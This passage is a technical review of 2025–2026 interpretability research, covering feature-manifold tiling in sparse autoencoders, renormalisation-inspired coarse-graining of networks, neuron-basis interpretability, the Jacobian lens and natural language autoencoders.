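Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether tiling could use up most of a large dictionary. A sparsity penalty encourages tiling because adding atoms to the dictionary can lower the total strength of the atoms used in a reconstruction. If evenly spaced atoms reconstruct a circle of radius 1 exactly, this total averages 1.27 with four atoms, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The gains soon become small for a circle, but higher-dimensional shapes have more room for tiles.

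In their model, concept i occurs with probability p_i and receives n_i of the N atoms. The total loss is Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where L_i is the loss on that concept. If every concept is a single direction, one atom each is enough, and a larger dictionary simply adds rarer concepts. For manifolds, they suppose that L_i(n) = n^(−β) and that p_i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), with concepts sorted from common to rare. At the best allocation, one more atom would help every concept equally, so

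n_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the dictionary learns grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, tiling a common manifold more finely lowers the loss more than learning a rare concept does, and the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many atoms learns only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million atoms learned just 3 million concepts.

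Nobody knows α or β for a real model. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew to at least 10,000 atoms. When they also let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which were in effect enough to capture the shape.

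The encoder is a likely reason. Suppose an atom becomes active when its dot product with the activation exceeds 0.45. At a radius of 0.5, the atom is active within 26 degrees of its direction, but at a radius of 2 it is active within 77 degrees, so one threshold cannot select the same narrow arc at both radii. Michaud and colleagues consider this result probably the strongest argument against their concern, since real features vary in strength. They also found few nearly parallel atoms in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, where heavy tiling should have produced many.

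### Building the groups into the dictionary

Groups of atoms formed after training can only be as good as the dictionary. If one atom responds to parts of several concepts, it links groups that should be separate. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) instead train dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. In the simplest version, the encoder keeps the blocks with the largest overall strength and sets the rest to zero. Strengths inside a block can be negative, so two directions are enough to represent a whole circle. In a simulation with known shapes, three versions of this design recovered each shape with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK dictionary. The simulated data came from the same additive mixture that the design assumes, which gave the blocks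 an advantage.

The additive mixture also treats concepts as smooth manifolds, a view that Bhalla and colleagues adopt only as a working assumption. If the weekdays are seven separate states, one atom per day is the right description, and the dictionary has not split up a circle. The angle of a curved line in an image is a better test because it varies continuously.

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and earlier work with sparse autoencoders found atoms that respond to the orientations in between. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found a single block of atoms that stays active at every orientation. As the curve makes one full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's output completes one cycle, 18% completes two and 12% completes three. When they fed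 the block a plain circle with matched noise, the two-cycle and three-cycle components each made up only 0.04% of the variation, so the trained block did not create them. The real networks in these tests all process or generate images, and the authors expect that other kinds of model will need other designs.

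## Coarse-graining: what can be discarded without changing behaviour

Dictionaries, fitted curves and principal components each leave out part of an activation. Researchers usually report the loss as a share of variance, but the network's output could depend heavily on the missing part. Physicists face a similar problem with magnets and fluids, which contain too many atoms to track individually. They use renormalisation, a family of methods for working out which details still matter at a larger scale. Several research groups are trying to adapt these methods to neural networks.

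### Renormalisation on a row of spins

An example is the Ising model of a magnet, here with its spins in a long row. Each spin s_i is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), only neighbours are coupled, and the probability of a whole pattern is

p(s) ∝ exp(K Σ s_i s_{i+1}).

The coupling K sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to agree. A renormalisation step has two parts, coarse-graining and rescaling.

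Coarse-graining removes the fine variables. Divide the row into blocks of two and let the left spin stand for its block. To remove a right spin, add up the probabilities for its two possible values. If its neighbours are s₁ and s₃, the sum is proportional to

e^(K(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁+s₃)),

which equals 2 cosh(2K) when the neighbours agree and 2 when they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ gives the same ratio if e^(2K′) = cosh(2K), so

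K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K).

We then rescale so that the distance between neighbouring surviving spins is one instead of two. The shorter row has the same form as the original, so we can repeat the step. Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Each step removes half the spins but leaves the statistics of the remaining ones unchanged. For example, the average of s₁s₃ is 0.58 both before and after the first step.

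A variable is relevant if small changes in it grow as we repeat the step, and irrelevant if they shrink. A weak coupling is irrelevant because K′ is about K², so a coupling of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, and large blocks behave almost independently. A weak magnetic field acting on a strongly coupled row is relevant. Each discarded spin aligns with its neighbours, so its response to the field adds to theirs, and the effective field doubles with every step. In general, a step that shrinks lengths by a factor b multiplies a small change by b^y, so the change grows if y is positive and shrinks if y is negative. For the field, b = 2 and y = 1.

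### An agenda for neural networks

In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues set out a research agenda that they call scale-aware interpretability. They want coarse-graining schemes that take four inputs:

- a set of features, which could be directions, neurons or anything else computed from the network;
- a scale that orders the features from coarse to fine, with a cutoff;
- one or more observables, the measurable quantities that the coarse description has to preserve;
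- an error budget, the largest acceptable change in the observables.

The scheme should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything below the cutoff.

For the weekday questions, the features could be the 4,096 principal components at layer 28, ordered by variance, with a cutoff after the second. The observables could be the probabilities of the seven day names, and the budget could be a change of at most 0.01 in each. The scheme would then require showing that discarding the other 4,094 components stays within this budget.

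The bound is the most ambitious part. Let c be the part of the activation that we keep, d the part we discard, and X the observable. Separation of scales holds within an error ε if

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for all allowed values d and d′ of the discarded part. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee this. Suppose a model behaves dangerously after a trigger phrase that occurs in one text in a million. A description that leaves out the trigger could have excellent average accuracy and still miss the behaviour completely. Greenspan and colleagues would ideally like a strict bound that covers such cases, but they consider a probabilistic version more achievable.

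They also distinguish implicit from explicit renormalisation. In an implicit scheme, the network itself does the coarse-graining during training or use. Their clearest example is an image generator that starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, with the broad composition appearing first and fine textures later. The noise level serves as the scale. An explicit scheme is a tool that researchers apply to a finished network, such as pruning neurons, truncating principal components or choosing a dictionary size. Ideally, the tool's cutoff would match the finest structure the network has learned.

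### Mapping entropy

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) applies a complete, explicit method to small networks to decide which neurons in a layer to keep, without using the labels or the loss. Physicists first developed the method to simplify models of large biological molecules.

The method records only whether each neuron's output is positive or negative, so every input gives a pattern φ of plus and minus signs. The frequency of a pattern in the dataset is its probability p(φ). Keeping only some of the neurons merges all patterns that agree on them into one reduced pattern Φ, with total probability P(Φ). To measure the loss, the method divides P(Φ) equally among the Ω(Φ) observed patterns that merged:

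p̄(φ) = P(Φ) / Ω(Φ).

The mapping entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities and the rebuilt ones:

S_map = Σ p(φ) ln( p(φ) / p̄(φ) ).

Among subsets with the same number of neurons, the best is the one with the lowest mapping entropy. An example is two neurons with the following pattern probabilities.

| Pattern | Original | Rebuilt from the first neuron | Rebuilt from the second neuron |
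|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| + − | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| − + | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| − − | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If we keep the first neuron, the last two rows are exactly right and the loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.105 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If we keep the second, every row is wrong and the loss is 0.215 nats. The method therefore keeps the first neuron.

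A more familiar measure, the uncertainty that remains about the discarded neuron, gives the opposite answer. It is 0.588 nats if we keep the first neuron and 0.478 if we keep the second. Here the mapping entropy is ln 2 minus this uncertainty, so it is lowest when the neuron we keep leaves the discarded one close to unpredictable. This is sensible if the discarded neuron is noise. But suppose a neuron is positive on half the inputs, is unrelated to every other neuron, and determines the correct label. Discarding it would add nothing to the mapping entropy but would ruin the classifier. The method misses this because it lacks what Greenspan's agenda calls an observable.

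Mele and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of networks in which a small "teacher" generates the answers and a larger "student" learns to reproduce them. In one pair, the teacher had 2 hidden neurons and the student had 10; in the other, they had 5 and 25. When the students were built from exact copies of the teachers' neurons, the method selected one copy of each teacher neuron, which is the smallest complete set.

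A little extra variation between copies could reverse this result, because the wrong choice does almost as well as the right one. In the smaller pair, the signs of the two teacher neurons are independent, so exact copies produce four patterns, each with a probability of about 1/4. Keeping two copies of the same teacher neuron merges these patterns into two pairs. Since the patterns in each pair are equally likely, splitting the pair's probability equally recovers their probabilities almost perfectly. With the 30,000 examples in the experiment, the expected loss is only about 0.00003 nats, all of it from sampling error, compared with zero for the right choice.

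Small differences between the copies changed the selection. Mele and colleagues added a random component of relative size η to each copy's weights. At η = 0.1, the best pair already consisted of two copies of the same teacher neuron, and the method had to keep four neurons to represent both teacher neurons equally. Students that learned from examples had an η of about 0.04 after training. Their smallest balanced selections had 4 neurons in the 10-neuron students and 15 in the 25-neuron students. Mele and colleagues interpret these larger selections as a measure of how much the copies still differ.

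The second test used signals that varied either slowly or quickly from one position to the next. A network with 30 hidden neurons learned to tell the two kinds apart. It developed 15 localised neurons, which each responded to a small stretch of the signal, and 15 neurons with wave-like weights across all of it. Either group alone was enough for the task. Early in training, the method selected the localised neurons. Later, it switched to the wave-like ones, except when it could keep only a few neurons. When it kept 15, it generally chose them all from one group.

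They then trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST collection, with the digits shifted to random positions. When they kept between 3 and 12 neurons, the selected subset was usually much more accurate than most random subsets of the same size. Every subset did badly with only 2 neurons, and with many more than 12, the choice of neurons hardly affected accuracy.

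Random subsets are a weak baseline, and Mele and colleagues left comparisons with standard pruning methods, which use weights or gradients, to future work. They also suggest applying the method to transformers, but in a layer with thousands of neurons, nearly every input would have its own sign pattern. If N inputs give N different patterns, each has probability 1/N, and dividing the probability of any merged group equally among its patterns returns exactly 1/N. Every possible subset then has a mapping entropy of zero, so the method cannot choose between them.

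### Eigenmodes of a kernel

Coarse-graining can also start from a kernel, which is a table of similarities between inputs. Each eigenvector of the table assigns one number to every input, so it can serve as a feature. These features are often called modes, and a coarse description keeps only those with the largest eigenvalues.

The empirical neural tangent kernel measures similarity by the effect of training. For one output f of a network with weights W_μ, it is

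K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ) (∂f(x′)/∂W_μ).

The entry is large if a small training step on x′ also changes the output on x. In very wide networks whose weights barely change, this kernel stays constant during training. Each step of gradient descent on squared error then multiplies the remaining error in a mode by (1 − aλ), where a is the learning rate and λ is the mode's eigenvalue. After 20 steps, about a millionth of the error remains if aλ is 0.5, and 98% remains if it is 0.001. The network therefore learns modes with larger eigenvalues faster, and a cutoff on the eigenvalue removes the slow ones. The weights of practical networks change too much for this theory to apply exactly.

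We therefore need experiments to tell whether the leading modes correspond to anything a trained network has learned. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) first tested this on a small network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29. Other researchers had already worked out the network's method, which uses sine and cosine waves in a and b and then in a + b and a − b. The eigenvalues dropped sharply at two points, marking off two groups of 56 modes each. The first group matched the waves in a and b almost perfectly, and the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b nearly as well. Random directions matched far less closely.

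The first match is weaker evidence of learning because it was present before training. At that stage, part of the kernel was roughly constant for pairs of sums that share a number in the same place, and zero for all other pairs. The eigenvectors of that part were therefore waves, for the same reason as in the weekday matrix earlier. The second match developed during training and improved fastest around the start of grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples begins to answer new ones correctly.

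Lin also tested a pretrained language model, Gemma-3-270M, on 1,024 short passages from simple stories. The features were grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. For 13 of 14 properties, the best kernel mode detected the property better than the best principal component of the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the kernel mode scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.799 for plurals, while the principal component scored 0.964 and 0.718. The kernel may have had an advantage because it uses gradients of the prediction and the labels describe the predicted word. Lin also notes that the evidence is correlational, since the experiments did not test whether changing a mode changes the model's behaviour.

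A gap in the eigenvalues could set the cutoff, so that researchers would not have to choose it. A proposal on the blog Fruit of Preterition turns the kernel into a random walk that mostly steps between similar inputs. If the inputs form two equal groups and the walk changes group in 1% of steps, one eigenvalue of the walk is 0.98, which corresponds to a timescale of −1/ln 0.98, or about 50 steps. If the walk mixes within each group in one or two steps, a clear gap separates the slow modes from the fast ones. The number of modes above the gap, including one constant mode, is the number of groups. If there is no gap, the kernel has no natural cutoff. Even with a clear gap, the discarded modes could still affect an observable, and bounding that effect would need a separate argument.

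### Block spins and grokking

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of grokking, is the closest imitation of the physics so far. The researchers trained 30 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, to add numbers modulo 97. The networks first reached 99% accuracy on new sums between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

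Forming blocks requires neighbours, but hidden neurons have no positions. The researchers therefore calculated a coupling J_ij for each pair of neurons, which measures how the loss responds to joint changes in the sizes of their weights. The coupling is strong if the two neurons respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output. They then gave each neuron a coordinate v_i by minimising

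Σ_{i<j} |J_ij| (v_i − v_j)²,

with the coordinates centred on zero and their overall spread fixed. This puts strongly coupled neurons close together. They kept only the resulting order, which turns the layer into a row like the row of spins.

The closest 2.5% of pairs had couplings 2.1 times as strong as the most distant 2.5%. In a random order, the average coupling did not depend on distance. This is a weak control because the ordering method is designed to put strong couplings close together. A fairer test would shuffle the couplings among the pairs and then apply the same ordering method.

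Next they merged neighbouring neurons into 250 blocks, adding up the couplings between the members of different blocks. They summarised each row by two numbers, the average coupling strength between nearest neighbours and between second neighbours. To find how blocking changes these numbers, they fitted a linear map to 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). The map's eigenvalues are 1.57 and −1.62. The base-2 logarithms of their absolute values are the exponents y_h = 0.65, which they associate with weight decay, and y_t = 0.69, which they associate with training time.

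In physics, two such exponents determine the way many measurable quantities change near a transition. Chen and colleagues derived five predictions and compared them with direct measurements of the networks. The last column of the table shows the values the formulas give if both exponents are 0.67.

| Exponent and formula | What it describes | From the blocks | Measured directly | Both exponents 0.67 |
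|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 − 1/y_t | Variation in loss between runs | 0.556 | 0.549 | 0.51 |
| β = (1 − y_h)/y_t | Change in total squared weights after the transition | 0.503 | 0.545 | 0.49 |
| γ = (2y_h − 1)/y_t | Variation in total squared weights between runs | 0.438 | 0.480 | 0.51 |
| ν = 1/y_t | Sharpening of the transition as the modulus grows | 1.444 | 1.400 | 1.49 |
| δ = y_h/(1 − y_h) | Response of the squared weights to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 | 2.03 |

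The predictions from the blocks are within 10% of the direct measurements. But a single exponent of 0.67 also gives all five values to within 10%, so the agreement supports little more than the value of one exponent. The two fitted exponents are so close because the map's eigenvalues are nearly equal and opposite, which Chen and colleagues attribute to reducing the map to two coordinates. The exponents in the theory describe a fixed point, where blocking leaves the couplings unchanged, but Chen and colleagues fitted their map around the epoch where test accuracy rose fastest.

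The main limitation here is that the analysis finds nothing that can be discarded. Both eigenvalues are larger than 1 in magnitude, so small changes grow in every direction of the two-number description. Keeping more coordinates might reveal directions that shrink.

### Where networks differ from magnets

Blocks are useful in most physical systems because distance determines which parts interact strongly. Networks have no agreed equivalent of distance. Closeness could mean that tokens are neighbours in the text, that inputs are similar under a kernel, or that neurons are strongly coupled in the loss, and these relations need not coincide. Attention can also connect distant tokens in a single step. Even in physics, a poor choice of what to remove complicates the description. Greenspan and colleagues point out that removing spins from a two-dimensional grid creates couplings between distant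 spins, which does not happen in a row. Deleting those couplings makes the description simple again, but the simplified description no longer preserves the observables exactly.

They accept that researchers will have to discover suitable notions of distance and scale for networks. They are optimistic because many different coarse-graining schemes in physics lead to the same large-scale theory. It is unknown whether networks share this property.

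Depth in a network can be read as coarse-graining, as when an image classifier turns a million pixel values into one label. In 2014, Mehta and Schwab argued that an early type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, carries out a form of renormalisation. Later work, recounted by Greenspan and colleagues, found that such networks do not always recover the large-scale features physicists look for. In a language model, depth can equally be read as refinement. The last token of a question about weekdays starts as a question mark, and by the final layers the model has narrowed the answer to a particular day. The residual stream also doesn't have to discard anything, since each layer adds to it.

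Proponents answer that depth is only one of several candidate scales. Fruit of Preterition, for example, treats depth, training time and repeated coarse-graining of a single trained network as separate directions. This makes the framework flexible, but also means a failure along one scale is little evidence against the whole framework.

A third difficulty is that a direction with little variance can have a large effect. Suppose an observable is X = 0.01u + 100v, where u has a standard deviation of 10 and v has one of 0.01. Then v accounts for about a millionth of the variance in the activations, but a typical change in v shifts X by about 1, compared with about 0.1 for u. Discarding v would therefore lose nearly all the information about X while barely reducing the variance. The weekday loop is a milder example, since keeping only the first principal component with Gupta and colleagues' clock-time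 prompts would preserve the time but remove the days.

Greenspan and colleagues cite low-variance directions as a sign that networks treat some detail as unimportant, but they insist that relevance depends on the observable. They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for variables that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect the large-scale result. They propose choosing observables that would reveal such an effect. One could also rank directions by their effect on the output, as measured by the pullback Fisher metric, which would put v first in the example above. However, that metric is accurate only for small steps, whereas separation of scales has to hold for every allowed change.

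As of February 2026, no bound of this kind existed for a large language model. Multiplying the maximum growth at each layer does not give a useful one. If each of 32 layers could at most double a discarded difference, the guaranteed limit at the output would be over four billion times the original difference, even if no real input came close to it. Random tests give tighter estimates but weaker guarantees. If 10,000 random changes to the discarded part all stay within the error budget, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such changes would exceed it. This result would not cover a change chosen by an attacker.

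Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales only in toy models and restricted settings at first. They plan to build a toy model with a known hierarchy of features and then develop a general tool from it, much as *Toy Models of Superposition* preceded sparse autoencoders. They argue that even a weak or conjectural form of separation would help limit how much dangerous behaviour could be hidden in fine detail.

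When a scheme fails, it may have failed for any of four reasons: the scale was wrong, the cutoff was wrong, the measure of relevance did not suit the computation, or a discarded feature was dangerously irrelevant. One of these can explain almost any failure, so a convincing test needs to fix all the choices in advance. For the weekday questions, researchers could commit to two components, the seven day probabilities and a budget of 0.01. They could then replace the other 4,094 components with values from other prompts, as tests of causal abstraction do, and count how often a probability changes by more than 0.01.

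## Neurons, learned features or sentences as units of description

A coarse-graining scheme starts from a set of features, and Greenspan and colleagues leave open whether these should be neurons, directions or something else. Starting in 2023, many researchers used learned dictionaries of features because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with better tools, while others moved to coarser units such as words and sentences.

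### Why the neuron axes are special

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's design singles out, which makes features more likely to line up with them. For example, two neurons that apply ReLU to the inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So the rotation changes what the layer computes. The design of the residual stream singles out no such axes, because the matrices that read from it and write to it can absorb any rotation.

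Most current language models use gated neurons. For an input x, neuron j has the value

n_j = SiLU(g_j · x) (u_j · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and it adds n_j w_j to the stream. The first factor is a gate, close to zero when g_j · x is strongly negative. The second can have either sign, so with the gate open the neuron adds either its fixed vector w_j or the opposite vector. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

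### The old case against neurons

The architecture gives features a reason to line up with neurons, but early evidence suggested that they didn't. A well-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding and trained sparse autoencoders instead. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in the one-layer transformer they studied scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Researchers usually attributed the poor interpretability of neurons to superposition.

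Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that part of the dictionaries' advantage came from an uneven comparison. Earlier studies had compared dictionary atoms with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which is expressed in the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead compared the atoms with the layer's neurons.

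Their test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". Let m be the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

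where m_none is the value with every neuron set to its average. Completeness is the same fraction when only the circuit is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. They chose the circuits on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. Neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did.

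A better ranking method closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionaries. The older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient of m over several steps between a singular and a plural sentence. The newer one, RelP, holds the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of the SiLU function fixed at their values for the given sentence. It then computes only one gradient and multiplies it by the change in the neuron's value between the two sentences. About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. The final test used the original model, so the approximation affected only the choice of neurons.

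A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since 200 meaningless neurons could score just as well. Agreement is also a simple task with two possible answers. A second experiment gives more evidence about meaning, using questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented single steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

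### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata's October 2026 essay is about whether individual neurons are readable. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that branch out during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

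Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100% were after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had coarser neurons. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind. Neurons thus become finer as the network grows, much as atoms become finer as the dictionary grows.

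The 90% figure is rough. Cammarata says it depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "iy" and "do it yourself" look like one job only to someone who knows the neuron's history. Blind ratings of real neurons mixed with random directions would be a fairer test.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, made the claim easier to measure. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on every token and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

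They then traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in each context and which later neurons used it, and grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have undone.

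Random text is an easy comparison, because the description "mentions Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's rivers. The simulation is better evidence, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it sounds. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed judging such damage by the reduction in training compute that would raise the loss equally. By that measure, inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually did as much damage as reducing the model's training compute by more than 90%. The Chinchilla scaling law puts the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove at 1.69. Under that law, if the loss starts at 2.00, a 2.9% rise to about 2.06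 is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute. That is still much less damage than Bushnaq reported for sparse autoencoders, even though the cut affects every layer.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

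| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure excludes an expert that processes every token in the model Tigges and colleagues tested. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, but ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router.

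A full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 entries, even if every neuron had a clear description. Neurons are easier to work with for narrow questions, such as why the model produced "are" rather than "is".

### Reading what a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have a single effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in layer 28 is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that it promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

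They interpret a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2026. The pullback Fisher metric uses the Jacobian for one prompt. The lens averages it over 1,000 prompts and over all later token positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final is the stream after the last layer. Multiplying an activation h by J_ℓ estimates its typical effect on the final stream. The model's own output matrix W_U then converts the result into a score for every token:

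scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h).

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, as if every layer used the same coordinates. Averaging over texts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its role in one text. But it hides effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score of "Friday" in half of all texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero.

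Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge of a fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

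The result applies only to concepts that a neuron adds at once, so a neuron could still promote one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has no entry for an effect such as advancing a character count. In roughly the first third of a model, the lens's output is mostly noise.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as ready-made tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. The neurons generally did better at detection than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

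The residual stream can have superposition even if individual neurons are readable. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 neuron output vectors share 4,096 dimensions, or about 112 vectors per dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not among neurons, because the need for it is much greater in the stream and having it everywhere would cause too much interference. This argument applies to networks near full capacity, and it would not explain how clean the neurons are in a network with spare capacity.

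### Describing an activation in words

The Jacobian lens can also turn a whole activation into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation can be written as a weighted sum of these vectors in many ways. The *Global Workspace* paper therefore defines the "J-space" as the set of points that are weighted sums of a few lens vectors, with no negative weights. The number of vectors allowed is somewhat arbitrary, as it is in a TopK dictionary.

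To test whether the model uses these words, researchers can swap an activation's coordinates along two lens vectors and leave everything perpendicular to them unchanged. Anthropic reports that such patterns affect the model's performance on reasoning tasks. For example, once "France" is present, the model can retrieve its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with complex internal reasoning. A description in words therefore keeps some intermediate conclusions and omits most of the processing that produces ordinary text.

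*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, accepts these main claims and calls the lens limited but useful, for example for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. One limitation is that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. This version recovered intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original and is still a single matrix per layer.

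### Describing an activation in sentences

A list of words does not show how they are related. "Monday", "four" and "Friday" could come from a question and its answer or from an unrelated timetable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use whole sentences instead. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Together they minimise the average of

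‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. Both models start as copies of the one under study and first learn from ordinary text summaries, after which they explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, which raises the figure to between 60 and 80%.

This objective doesn't require the sentences to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the texts' ordinary meaning.

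The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. With strong enough steering, this worked about half the time. In another experiment, they asked the model for an odd number but told it that it would be rewarded for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than steering with a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't include the answer it produced.

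The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training did not reduce their rate. General themes were more reliable than details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although this pattern was noisy. These checks apply only to claims about the input text, which anyone can look up. Claims about what the model believes are more useful but harder to verify.

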